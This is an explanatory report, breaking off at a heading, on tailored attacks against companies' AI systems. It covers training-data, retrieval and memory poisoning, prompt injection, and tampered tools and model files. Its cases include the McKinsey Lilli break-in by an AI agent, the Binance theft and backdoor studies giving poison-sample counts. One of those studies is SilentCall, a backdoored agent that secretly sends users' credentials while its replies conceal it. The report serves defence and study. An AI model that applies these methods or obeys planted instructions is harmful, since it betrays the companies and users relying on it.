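# Tailored attacks on companies' AI systems: poisoned data, contaminated supply chains and damage to brands

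## The parts of a company's AI system and who can write to them

Many companies now use AI systems built on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own. A company usually rents or downloads a model from a specialist developer, adapts it with its own records, connects it to its documents and software, and makes it available to staff or customers. At each of these steps the system takes in material from elsewhere, and anyone who can write that material can change what the system says or does.

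In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters data in a model's training set. Other attackers place false documents where a finished system looks up information, or tamper with a model or software package that many organisations share. An attack can also damage a company's reputation, for instance when the company's assistant gives customers false answers. An attack is tailored, or bespoke, when the attacker uses knowledge of one target's systems, data or staff to design it.

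All of these attacks depend on write access, the ability to add or change something that the system uses. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a security vendor's guide, traces that access to stolen credentials, accounts with excessive permissions, misused cloud privileges and insiders. This fits a company's internal stores, but an AI assistant also reads web pages, customers' emails and uploaded files, which attackers can write to without breaking in.

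### An insurer's claims assistant

Suppose an insurer builds an AI assistant for motor claims. The assistant reads each claim, checks the policy, answers the customer's questions and drafts a decision. It also pays small claims without human approval. An attacker with a stake in a repair garage wants the assistant to accept that garage's estimates without an inspection.

The insurer starts with a pretrained model from an outside developer. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer feeds the model text, mostly from the web. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Nobody reads all this text line by line, because there is too much of it. A model with 520 billion weights calls for about 11 trillion tokens, according to an estimate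 cited by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The insurer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. It uses 20,000 past claims with the letters its staff wrote. Next, it asks claims handlers to pick the better of two drafts and trains the model towards the drafts they prefer. Post-training means all training after pretraining, including any the developer did before delivery.

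From here on the weights stay fixed, and everything else reaches the model as context, the text it reads while composing an answer. The system prompt comes first and holds the insurer's standing instructions, such as the largest sum the assistant may approve. When a question arrives, the system retrieves relevant documents, such as the policy wording and the list of approved garages, and adds them to the context, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A memory store adds notes from earlier conversations with the same user. The assistant also has tools, which are functions in other software that the model can call to read the claims database, send an email or make a payment. A system that calls tools repeatedly and feeds the results back into its own context is an agent. All of this depends on ordinary software packages, servers and model files.

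| Part | In the insurer's system | Who can normally write to it | How long a malicious change lasts | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | General language model from an outside developer | The developer; indirectly, anyone whose web pages enter the training data | As long as the insurer uses that model or one derived from it | A different model, or retraining on clean data |
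| Fine-tuning data | Past claims, letters, staff preferences | Data team, labelling contractors, staff who rate drafts; indirectly, customers whose letters are on file | Until the insurer replaces the fine-tuned model, even if it deletes the data sooner | Fine-tuning a clean base model again on clean data |
| Retrieval documents | Policy wording, garage list, uploaded estimates | Staff with access to the document store; customers and garages, if the system indexes uploads; any web author, if it searches the web | As long as the document or a copy stays in the index | Deleting the document and refreshing the index |
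| Memory | Notes from earlier conversations | The assistant, on the strength of what it reads from users and documents | Across later conversations with that user | Deleting the note |
| Current conversation | The customer's messages and attachments | The customer, and the author of anything the customer pastes or attaches | Until the conversation ends | Starting a new conversation |
| System prompt and configuration | Standing instructions, spending limits, tool settings | The insurer's developers and administrators | Until someone restores the earlier version | Restoring a known good version |
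| Tools | Database lookup, email, payments | The tool's supplier and the insurer's developers; for the data a tool returns, anyone who can write to its source | While the tool stays installed or the false data stays in place | Replacing the tool or correcting the source |
| Software and model files | Packages, servers, model storage | Package maintainers, infrastructure staff, anyone with upload rights to the storage | Until the insurer replaces the affected copy | Reinstalling from a verified version and changing exposed credentials |

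The indirect writers in the first two rows are easy to overlook. Some publishers distribute a training dataset as a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker may be able to buy domains on that list and serve new content from them. Controlling a relatively small portion of the dataset can be enough. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attack techniques on AI, also classifies the manipulation of feedback as training data poisoning. If the insurer trains on customers' ratings of its answers, customers can write to its training data by rating those answers.

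A change to the weights is also the hardest to remove. Vassilev and colleagues cite research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular input (the trigger) is present. In that research, backdoors survived both a later user's fine-tuning and additional safety training. So the insurer cannot count on fine-tuning on its own 20,000 claims to remove a backdoor that was in the model on delivery. According to Vectra AI, the working remedy is still expensive retraining on verified data.

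Retrieval exists partly to avoid that expense. The insurer can change its garage list in the morning and the assistant will use the new list the same day, without retraining. An attacker who can edit the list can change the assistant's answers just as quickly. Removing malicious text is usually just as quick too, but MITRE notes that an attacker can write one document so that the model treats part of it as a second, separate document. An administrator who searches the store for that second document will not find it.

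Attackers can also change the instructions a model receives without changing its weights or the insurer's own system prompt file. Some model file formats package the weights with templates that assemble the prompt, and an attacker can alter those templates. MITRE added an entry for this technique in July 2026.

A tool can carry out an attack even when the model's request is proper. MITRE gives the example of an email tool that sends the requested message and silently adds a blind-copy recipient. Companies often get their tools from outside. In *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) put the number of public servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, above 10,000. They argue that defences designed for systems that only take in text and return text do not fully carry over to systems that fetch outside data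 and act on it. In the insurer's case, filtering the wording of replies does nothing about a transfer the payment tool has already made.

The bottom row of the table covers contaminated packages and carelessness with storage. Vectra AI cites a MITRE case study from September 2023 that found more than 8,000 private container registries (stores for packaged software) exposed on the internet. The case was an exercise rather than a criminal incident. About 70% of the registries gave outsiders write access, and they held over 1,000 distinct AI models. An outsider with that access can replace one model with another.

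### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort the harm from an attack into failures of confidentiality, availability and integrity. Confidentiality fails when information reaches people who should not have it, such as when the assistant reveals one customer's medical report to another. Availability fails when legitimate users cannot get timely and reliable service. Integrity fails when the system departs from its intended purpose and produces what the attacker wants.

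Poisoning is mainly an attack on integrity. The insurer's assistant still answers promptly in its usual tone, but it also approves the garage's estimates. An outage would bring complaints within minutes, and leaked data might turn up somewhere, but a wrong approval looks like any other until someone checks it against the facts. MITRE notes that business processes in general can also look fine after an attacker has altered them.

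Poisoning can compromise more than integrity. Vassilev and colleagues also describe poisoning that degrades a model until it is useless, which is an availability attack, and they list backdoors among the routes to private data. (They use "privacy" for what most security writers call "confidentiality".) For generative AI they add a fourth heading, misuse, for attacks that get around the owner's restrictions on what a system may produce. Those attackers mostly want forbidden output for themselves, whereas the garage's ally wants other people to receive wrong output.

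### What remains when the malicious text is gone

An attacker could cause the same wrong approval in four ways. One way to tell them apart is to ask what has changed in the system after the insurer finds and deletes the malicious text.

Data poisoning changes the model's weights. Even if the insurer deletes the false claim files from its training set, the assistant will go on approving the garage's estimates, because the model has already learned from those files.

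Retrieval poisoning means planting documents in a source that the system searches at run time. It does not change the model, so once the false garage list is removed from the index, the next answer draws on the real one.

Memory poisoning leaves a note in the assistant's memory. If an email led the assistant to record that the garage is "pre-approved", that note shapes later conversations until somebody finds it, even if the email is long gone.

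Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. It works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The insurer's rules, the customer's question and the garage's estimate all arrive as one run of text, so the model may follow a sentence in the estimate that reads like an order. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs commands hidden in ordinary input. In direct injection, the user types the malicious text. In indirect injection, a third party puts it in something the system will read, and the user is often the victim. Neither kind, on its own, carries over to the next conversation, but any payment the assistant has already made still stands.

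These attacks can combine. A planted document may simply state something false, but if it carries a hidden instruction, it is both retrieval poisoning and prompt injection. An injection can also cause the assistant to write a memory note, so its effects can outlast the current turn. MITRE points out that a malicious instruction can affect the rest of a conversation thread, which may run over several sessions and, in a shared channel, involve several people. A comparison from the security vendor NeuralTrust puts the persistence of prompt injection at zero, on the ground that the instruction vanishes after the current turn, but this is too low even for an injection that saves nothing to memory.

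Vendors and the trade press tend to call all four "poisoning". JumpCloud's *What is Memory Poisoning?* describes false entries in a retrieval knowledge base, and NeuralTrust counts the retrieval index as part of an agent's long-term memory. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, groups retrieval, shared sessions and memory in a single risk category, which PointGuard AI summarises in *OWASP ASI06*. Vectra AI separates prompt injection from poisoning, but its "context poisoning" includes planting text in log entries for an AI agent to read and act on, which is an injection by the definition above. This loose usage can lead a company to fix the wrong part of its system. For example, an insurer that responds to a report of "memory poisoning" by clearing the assistant's notes will leave a false document in the index.

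### How NIST and MITRE classify these attacks

In NIST's taxonomy (AI 100-2, 2025 edition), Vassilev and colleagues use "poisoning" more narrowly, for attacks during training. The attacker interferes with either the data (data poisoning) or the model and its training process (model poisoning). They use the phrase "knowledge base poisoning" for retrieval, but list it as a technique of indirect prompt injection, because they sort attacks on generative AI partly by what the attacker controls: training data, the model, the queries, or "resources", meaning documents and web pages that the model takes in while running. A false garage list is a resource, so it falls under injection even if it contains no instruction. The taxonomy's index has no separate entry for memory poisoning, and its discussion of agents mentions memory only as a feature that some agents have.

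MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, arranges its ATLAS catalogue by the attacker's aim at each step. ATLAS has separate entries for Training Data Poisoning, RAG Poisoning, AI Agent Context Poisoning (which includes memory) and LLM Prompt Injection, so the four attacks are easier to find there than in NIST's document. Vectra AI places the first three under "Persistence", the aim of keeping a foothold. The catalogue changes quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies in version 5.0.0, and by July 2026 Vectra AI counted 101 techniques and 68 case studies.

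ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means it has worked in a research setting, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team test (an authorised attack to find weaknesses) or on a realistic system, and "Realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident. In the July 2026 data, MITRE grades training data poisoning and prompt injection as Realized, and retrieval and memory poisoning as Demonstrated. The grades reflect the best evidence so far and don't measure how often a technique is used. A single grade can also cover several kinds of system. The entry for training data poisoning includes predictive systems such as spam filters as well as language models, so its grade does not establish that anyone has poisoned a language model like the insurer's.

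## What makes an attack tailored to one company

An attacker can use any technique in MITRE's catalogue against one chosen company, or against whichever company happens to be exposed. An attack is tailored when it has three marks:

- The attacker studied this target.
- The attacker shaped the method to fit what the study turned up.
- The attacker wanted an effect that depends on this target and would be worth little elsewhere.

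The fraud against the insurer's claims assistant has all three. The garage's ally learned that the assistant pays claims below a certain limit without human approval, kept the estimates under that limit, and wanted approvals for one particular garage. The same false documents would be useless against an insurer with a different limit and no customers near the garage.

An untailored attack can seriously harm a company without depending on anything about it. A scanning bot, for example, sends the same test to millions of internet addresses and breaks in wherever the test succeeds. Its operator may learn the victim's name only afterwards. In indiscriminate data poisoning, someone plants text on public web pages without knowing which developers will collect it as training data or which companies will use the resulting models.

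Many attacks are only partly tailored. A criminal who pastes a company's name into a stock phishing email has studied the company a little and hardly shaped the attack to fit it. An attacker can also spread poisoned data widely but still target one company, by choosing a trigger phrase that occurs naturally only in that company's documents.

### Two firms with the same flaw

Suppose two engineering firms use the same document-search software, and both have left open a page where anyone can edit the index without logging in. Each firm has an AI assistant that reads the index and helps price bids. A bot finds the first firm's page while scanning the internet. It deletes the files and leaves a ransom demand, as it does with every open page it finds.

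A rival finds the second firm's page after months of work. It has read the firm's job adverts to learn which software the firm runs, and the firm's past tenders to learn how it prices steel. The rival then changes one cost figure in one document, a week before the two companies bid for the same bridge.

When a tailored attack on one firm and a general attack on another exploit the same flaw, both firms need the same repair. Nobody could tell from the software which firm had suffered the tailored attack, because tailoring is a property of the attack and not of the weakness it exploits.

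The first firm knows that something happened, and other victims of the same bot have probably described it, but the second firm may suspect nothing. No other company has seen the altered figure, and a search for malicious software will not find it. The firm can discover it only by checking the bid against real steel prices. Closing the page also gets rid of the bot, whereas the rival still wants the bridge contract and has a reason to look for another way in.

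If the bot's operator sells its access to the rival, the untargeted break-in becomes a tailored attack as soon as the rival starts reading the firm's documents. The attack is still tailored if the rival uses software to do the months of reading in two hours, because the definition requires the attacker to study the firm but doesn't set how long that must take.

### McKinsey's assistant, Lilli

The second variation is close to something that happened in early 2026. Staff at the consulting firm McKinsey use an internal AI assistant called Lilli, launched in 2023, to search the firm's research, analyse documents and prepare client work. It handles more than 500,000 prompts a month. CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, used an AI agent to try to break into it. According to the startup's own account, *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent began with a domain name,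 no login and no inside knowledge, and within two hours it could read and write the entire live database.

CodeWall also writes that the agent itself suggested McKinsey as a target. The founder, Paul Price, told The Stack, a technology news site, that he had asked a model for high-profile organisations with public rules for reporting security flaws, along with a few other criteria. The model therefore suggested McKinsey based on criteria Price had set.

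The agent first found Lilli's technical documentation on the open internet. The documentation listed more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where a program accepts requests from other software. Twenty-two required no login, and one of those saved users' searches to the database. The software handled the text of each search safely, but it copied the labels of the data fields straight into its database commands, which made SQL injection possible. The database's error messages repeated those labels, so the agent could see how each attempt had failed and adjust the next. After fifteen rounds, the agent was receiving live data. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years.

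CodeWall reported that it could reach the accounts of 57,000 users, 3.68 million passages from the documents that Lilli retrieves, 728,000 files and 46.5 million messages from staff chats. The same database held Lilli's system prompts, so an attacker could have rewritten them with a single command. CodeWall does not claim to have changed any.

Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* and DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) both put the number of writable system prompts at 95. CodeWall itself counts 95 "configs", meaning prompts and model settings together. It lists them among the things its agent found beyond the database, but then says the prompts were in the database. It is therefore uncertain how many prompts an attacker could have rewritten.

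CodeWall reported the flaw on 1 March. The next day, McKinsey closed the open endpoints, took a development environment offline and removed the documentation from public view. CodeWall published its account on 9 March. Two days later, McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) and said it had fixed the flaw within hours. It also said that an investigation supported by an outside forensics company had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data.

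In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up* (2026), the security analyst Edward Kiledjian finds the flaw credible but much of the rest unproven. He mainly objects that CodeWall doesn't distinguish between the data its agent could have reached, the data it opened and the data it copied out. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and its totals may be row counts rather than records the agent retrieved. Kiledjian also wants more detail on the two hours, because this kind of injection usually extracts data slowly.

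The two companies' statements don't contradict each other. McKinsey's denial covers client data, while CodeWall describes its agent coming across a real employee's identifier, which is not client data. Price also told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended the blog post before publication. If so, CodeWall is unlikely to have invented its account outright, though McKinsey has never endorsed the figures. The flaw, the missing logins and the quick repair are well supported, but the totals rest on the word of CodeWall, which was looking for customers.

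Sources also disagree about whether McKinsey had authorised the test. Price regards the firm's public disclosure policy as explicit permission. Kiledjian replies that nobody has confirmed that the policy covered Lilli's live systems. DHInsights describes the hack as part of McKinsey's disclosure programme, which invites outsiders to probe designated systems, but doesn't say whether Lilli was one of them. If it was not, the hack was a well-intentioned but unauthorised intrusion rather than a red-team test.

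The attack meets only part of the definition. The agent studied Lilli and shaped its injection to Lilli's error messages, but it did not seek an effect specific to McKinsey, such as changing the advice that consultants receive.

### When the database holds an AI's instructions

Several security specialists object to calling this an AI attack. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, said it "wasn't an AI vulnerability at its core", according to The Stack. Kiledjian calls it a conventional application security failure. Michael D'Angelo agrees about the entry route in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*. D'Angelo co-founded Promptfoo, which sells tests for AI systems, so he might have been expected to call it an AI attack.

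The objection is correct about how the agent got in. Requiring a login on every endpoint and handling field names safely would have stopped the agent, which never had to trick the model. But the damage an intruder can do once inside depends on what is stored there.

A changed system prompt can affect every answer an assistant gives, whereas a changed record in a customer database misleads only the people who look at that record. Lilli handles 500,000 prompts a month, or around 16,000 a day. A change to a system prompt that governed a tenth of them would affect about 1,600 answers a day, on subjects the intruder had never thought about. D'Angelo adds that an edit to the retrieval settings could change which documents the assistant finds, and an edit to the permissions could lead it to reveal one employee's history to another. In each case, the model would be correctly following corrupted instructions.

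Storing prompts this way can also bypass the checks that companies apply to software. Programmers normally submit code changes for review, and the company keeps the earlier version. When someone edits a prompt in a database, the change may not be reviewed and the earlier version may be lost. CodeWall also says that a modified prompt leaves no log trail. Kiledjian rejects this as too absolute, because a company can log changes to its database, keep versions of its prompts and watch for odd behaviour. It is not publicly known whether McKinsey did any of this.

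Ordinary software has long kept rules in databases too. If an intruder changes a discount stored in an online shop's database, the shop charges the same wrong price every time, and an accountant can recompute it. An instruction telling an AI system to be a little more optimistic about one industry would skew thousands of differently worded answers, none of them plainly wrong. This is a difference of degree, but it is large enough to matter to a firm that sells judgement.

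The Lilli database would also have helped an attacker tailor the attack. Breaking in required no knowledge of consulting, but writing a damaging and believable instruction would require knowing what consultants ask, which sources they trust and what instructions the existing prompts contain. By CodeWall's account, the database held all of this, so one break-in would have let an attacker both change Lilli and work out what to change. Nobody has shown how well such a change would have worked. Lilli's users are specialists, and some of them would presumably have noticed bad advice in their own field.

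### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking group, and North Korea denied it, as Greig (2026) reports in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*. Most of what outsiders know about the method comes from Binance's own report of 3 November, which Muncaster (2026) quotes at length in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*.

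| Date in 2026 | What the attackers did | What they gained |
|---|---|---|
| June | Used a malicious search advert to pass a wallet engineer a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs | The engineer's role and information about colleagues, before Binance replaced the computer and changed the credentials |
| September | Posed as recruiters and sent a second engineer a coding test that contained malicious software | Control of that engineer's work computer |
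| 20 October | Used an internal Binance AI tool from that computer | Control of two wallet engineers' computers, and a credential for deploying software |
| 29 October, 17:15 to 19:56 | Logged on to one of those computers and deployed a program with the stolen credential | Use of the service that approves transfers |
| 29 October, from 20:05 | Moved funds out of Binance's wallets | About $6.3 billion, of which Binance and others had frozen some $2.85 billion by 3 November |

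The campaign may not have been tailored at first. A search advert catches whoever clicks on it, so the June infection could have been hardly more selective than a bot's sweep. The infection became useful when the attackers saw whom they had caught. Binance responded properly by replacing the machine and the credentials it could, but the attackers still knew who worked on the wallets.

The engineer in June had been trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance had dealt with that infection, and the attackers got back in through the job interview. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, therefore makes too much of the coding tool. Vibe coding is having an AI write software from plain-language requests.

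The attackers tailored the interview to one person, the second engineer, who was looking for a new job and whose profile on a recruitment site listed Binance as the current employer. A supposed project director made contact, and a supposed human resources officer held the first interview and shared a social media account full of personal photographs and videos. After meeting the fake company's "chief executive", the engineer downloaded the coding test onto a Binance computer. The malicious code ran during set-up, replaced part of a genuine development tool and evaded the computer's security software.

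Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, points out in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that the lure also gives an employee who becomes suspicious after such an interview a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to job hunting on a company laptop. Segal had no information that this happened at Binance, but describes it as a weakness in any company that attackers approach this way.

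Segal also argues that Binance's AI tool was the only new element in the theft. The tampered installer, the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and the over-broad permission to deploy software were all familiar, and "none of it required a model". Segal says security experts have spent years asking what attackers could do with AI, but few have asked what attackers could do with the AI tools their victims already run.

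This is persuasive given the public record, but that record has little detail on this point. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the techniques, but the passages Muncaster quotes do not explain how the attackers used the tool to get into two more computers. They may have used a prompt injection, or they may have found that the tool could already run commands on colleagues' machines. In the second case, a tool without AI but with the same permissions would have worked just as well. Binance later rebuilt both the tool and its access controls, which fits either explanation. The theft shows that an internal AI tool can be a step towards a company's most valuable systems, but it is not evidence that anyone poisoned or deceived a model.

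### Insiders

The Binance attackers spent months working out who did what. An employee knows that already, and has a working login as well.

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, announced that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of models in a research project. Posts on Chinese social media had claimed that the sabotage affected more than 8,000 specialised processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those claims seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. In November Chinese media reported that the company was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

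The company described interference with training jobs that disrupted research, not false data planted to teach a model hidden behaviour. In NIST's terms, this is closer to model poisoning than to data poisoning. An insider who wanted a lasting effect could have chosen a method that was harder to notice. In the insurer's case, a claims handler who rates drafts for the training set could favour one garage for months, and each rating would look like a matter of opinion.

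Tailoring, as defined here, is not a measure of the attacker's skill. A junior employee can make a small change that fits the company perfectly, while a skilled outsider may need months to find out that such a change is possible.

### What AI agents do to the cost of tailoring

Tailoring has traditionally protected smaller companies by being expensive. A rational thief attacks when the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost. Suppose that a tailored campaign costs $200,000 and works one time in twenty. It then pays only against targets worth more than $4 million to the thief. If an AI agent cuts the cost to $2,000 and the odds stay the same, the threshold falls to $40,000, and a dishonest garage might consider it. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

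The best public evidence for such a fall is the Lilli case. Price told The Stack that the break-in used $20 worth of tokens. A conventional scanner runs a fixed set of tests on every site, whereas CodeWall's agent read one system's documentation, found something odd in its error messages and devised an attack to suit that system. If an operator can repeat that at thousands of companies, the same program can both scan for any victim and study each one, and the old distinction between the two starts to disappear.

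The $20, however, leaves out the cost of building the agent and the time of the people who ran it. It also comes from one success, and CodeWall has not said how many other organisations its agent tried without result. If each attempt used $20 in tokens and the agent succeeded at one company in a hundred, each success would cost $2,000, which would still be cheap. The agent was also attacking a web application with missing logins, a kind of target that gives quick and exact feedback on every attempt.

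Attackers get slower feedback when they target people. The Binance attackers had to find an engineer who was looking for work and then gain that engineer's trust. Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attempts in 2026, many of them with fake interviews or disguised developer tools, so these groups were already able to try often. Security experts believe that North Korean hackers use AI for target research and social engineering, according to *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026). *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a similar view from researchers who spoke to Bloomberg. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said after the theft that AI was making hacking "so much easier", as quoted in *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

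None of this contradicts Segal's claim that the theft did not require a model, since the thieves could still have used one. Landymore wonders whether AI produced the fake recruiter's photographs and videos, but has no evidence that it did. It is also unclear whether the last interview took place by text, as Landymore reports, or by video call, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. For a video call, the attackers would have needed a convincing face, real or generated.

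Binance is a poor test of whether tailoring an attack now takes less effort, because a theft of $6.3 billion would justify years of work by a large team even without AI. Tailored attacks on companies too small to have justified the effort before would be better evidence, but neither of these cases involves such a company.

AI agents have so far demonstrated the least ability at the stage where an attacker decides what to change. CodeWall's agent found the prompts and stopped there. To profit from rewriting them, someone would have had to choose a client, an industry and a way to skew the advice, and then hold a financial position that gained from it. An agent may be able to help make those choices, particularly with millions of internal messages to read. But the attacker has to have a stake in the outcome, just as the fraud on the insurer needs somebody with an interest in a garage.

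## How planted training documents change a model

An attacker who can't get into the company's prompts or documents can instead write some of the text that a model learns from. The garage's ally, for example, could plant claim letters in which one unusual phrase always comes just before an approval.

Each training passage adjusts the weights slightly towards predicting the tokens it contains. A common phrase appears in millions of passages with many different continuations, so no single passage changes the prediction much. The attacker's trigger phrase hardly occurs outside the planted letters. If an approval follows it every time, every adjustment moves the weights in the same direction, and almost nothing in the clean data counteracts this. If half the letters ended in a refusal instead, the adjustments would largely cancel out.

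This also explains why the model keeps working normally. Nearly all of the training data is clean, and training on it corrects any change that spills over into ordinary answers. Adding a million clean documents that never contain the trigger dilutes the attack less than one might expect, because they don't show the model what should follow the trigger. They can still weaken the attack slowly, since the model uses the same weights for every task.

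Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate exactly how strong a backdoor trigger must be in a very small two-class classifier. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts each example in a fixed direction by an amount α (the strength of the trigger) and gives it the wrong label. If the classifier can only weigh the inputs it receives, the α needed for a given success rate grows as π^(−1/2) as π shrinks, so an attacker who plants a hundredth as many examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. A neural network can also learn a new feature that detects the trigger. In that case α grows only as π^(−1/4), and the same attacker needs a trigger about three times as strong.

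In both cases, accuracy on clean inputs changes only by an amount of order π², where π is the fraction of training examples that are poisoned. If one example in a thousand is poisoned, the change is on the order of one in a million. Poisoning also has a larger effect, proportional to π, but this moves the two clean classes' margins in opposite directions, so the errors it adds in one class offset those it removes from the other.

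Seddik and Seddik found the same gap between the two kinds of learning in networks trained on small images. But they did not test language models, and trigger strength has no obvious equivalent in text. Their result also implies that a fixed number of planted examples becomes less effective as the clean data grows. If the clean data grows twentyfold and the number of planted examples stays the same, π falls twentyfold, and even the feature-learning classifier needs a trigger about twice as strong.

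### Backdoors, planted beliefs and general damage

A backdoor depends on its trigger, so researchers measure how often the behaviour appears with the trigger (the attack success rate) and without it.

Belief manipulation shifts the answers a model gives everyone about a subject, such as which of two garages does better work, without needing a trigger. Even a clean model favors one answer, so researchers compare the poisoned model with an otherwise identical one that never trained on the planted text.

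General degradation makes a model worse at everything. The usual measure is perplexity on ordinary text, which for n tokens is

exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) ).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. An attacker who wants to stay hidden tries to avoid raising the model's perplexity, since a developer's routine tests would detect the increase.

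People often quote a finding about one of these effects as if it covered all of them. The name of one much-studied attack, the denial-of-service backdoor, adds to the confusion because it suggests general degradation. The attack makes a model produce gibberish only after the trigger appears.

### The 250-document result

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens, the attacker would have to plant 260 million. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share.

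They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio researchers call Chinchilla-optimal because it makes good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount, which brought the total to eight set-ups. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data for each set-up, at random positions, and ran every combination with three random seeds, producing 72 models.

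The planted documents created a denial-of-service backdoor, which makes a model produce broken text when a trigger appears in its input. The team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. A rise in perplexity of more than 50 meant the text was visibly broken. With 250 or 500 planted documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

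The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-weight model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the planted documents made up 0.00016% of its training data, or about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model, trained on its standard 12 billion tokens, they made up 0.0035%. The attack worked about equally well on both models, although the planted share was more than twenty times smaller for the larger one.

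Larger models learn more from each example, so their faster learning could have hidden a dilution effect. The runs with half and double the data make this less likely, because they changed the amount of clean text without changing the model's size. The backdoors also took hold after a similar number of planted documents in models of every size, most consistently in the runs with 500.

The figure of 250 is specific to this backdoor, though, and producing gibberish is a crude behaviour. The team therefore tested a more specific one, switching from English to German after the trigger. To save money, they used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. Its developers had published intermediate versions, so the team could resume pretraining from the halfway point. They varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended on the number of planted examples.

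The team also started from versions of Pythia that had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text. Four batches of only planted text were enough each time. A batch held 1,024 sequences, so this took about 4,000 examples, far more than 250. Part of the reason may be that the planted examples were packed so densely, since the team needed more in total when they put more in each batch. They suspect the effect depends on the number of successive weight updates that include planted text, and all the examples in one batch share a single update.

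### Poisoning the fine-tuning data

Souly and colleagues ran similar experiments on fine-tuning, the stage that a company like the insurer controls. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many planted examples the attack needed.

They repeated the German experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the company's public fine-tuning service. The attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 planted examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. A curve the team fitted to the results suggests that the number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, which is almost no growth over this range.

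In the insurer's fine-tuning set of 20,000 past claims, 90 letters would be 0.45%, and a busy garage could easily have that many on file. Doubling the dataset to dilute them would achieve very little, so the insurer should ask how many records any one outsider could have written, rather than what share they make up. It also shouldn't treat 90 as a safe limit, because on GPT-3.5 the number needed to pass 80% fell from 90 to 20 when the team raised the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights.

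Percentages can also make similar results look different. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a success rate above 90% when 2% of the refusal examples in a fine-tuning set were poisoned. The set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 were refusals, so the 2% was 90 examples, or about 0.4% of the whole set.

A more complicated behaviour takes more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to make an extra tool call that sends the user's credentials to an attacker whenever a certain cue appears in the system prompt. The agent's reply mentions only the work the user asked for. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights 161 times, using 25 to 3,181 planted examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of the requests with the cue.

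No run with fewer than 750 planted examples installed it, even where those examples made up almost half of the data. From about 1,000, runs commonly installed it. Near the threshold, the result depended on chance. In one case, four runs that differed only in their random seed finished with nearly identical training losses, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. An attacker near the threshold cannot count on success, and a developer watching the loss would see nothing unusual.

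Adding clean conversations that resemble the planted ones but lack the cue doesn't remove the backdoor and can make it harder to find, because they teach the agent when to behave normally. When there were at least as many clean examples as planted ones, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors fired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When the planted examples outnumbered the clean ones, only 7 of 27 fired that rarely.

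### What further clean training removes

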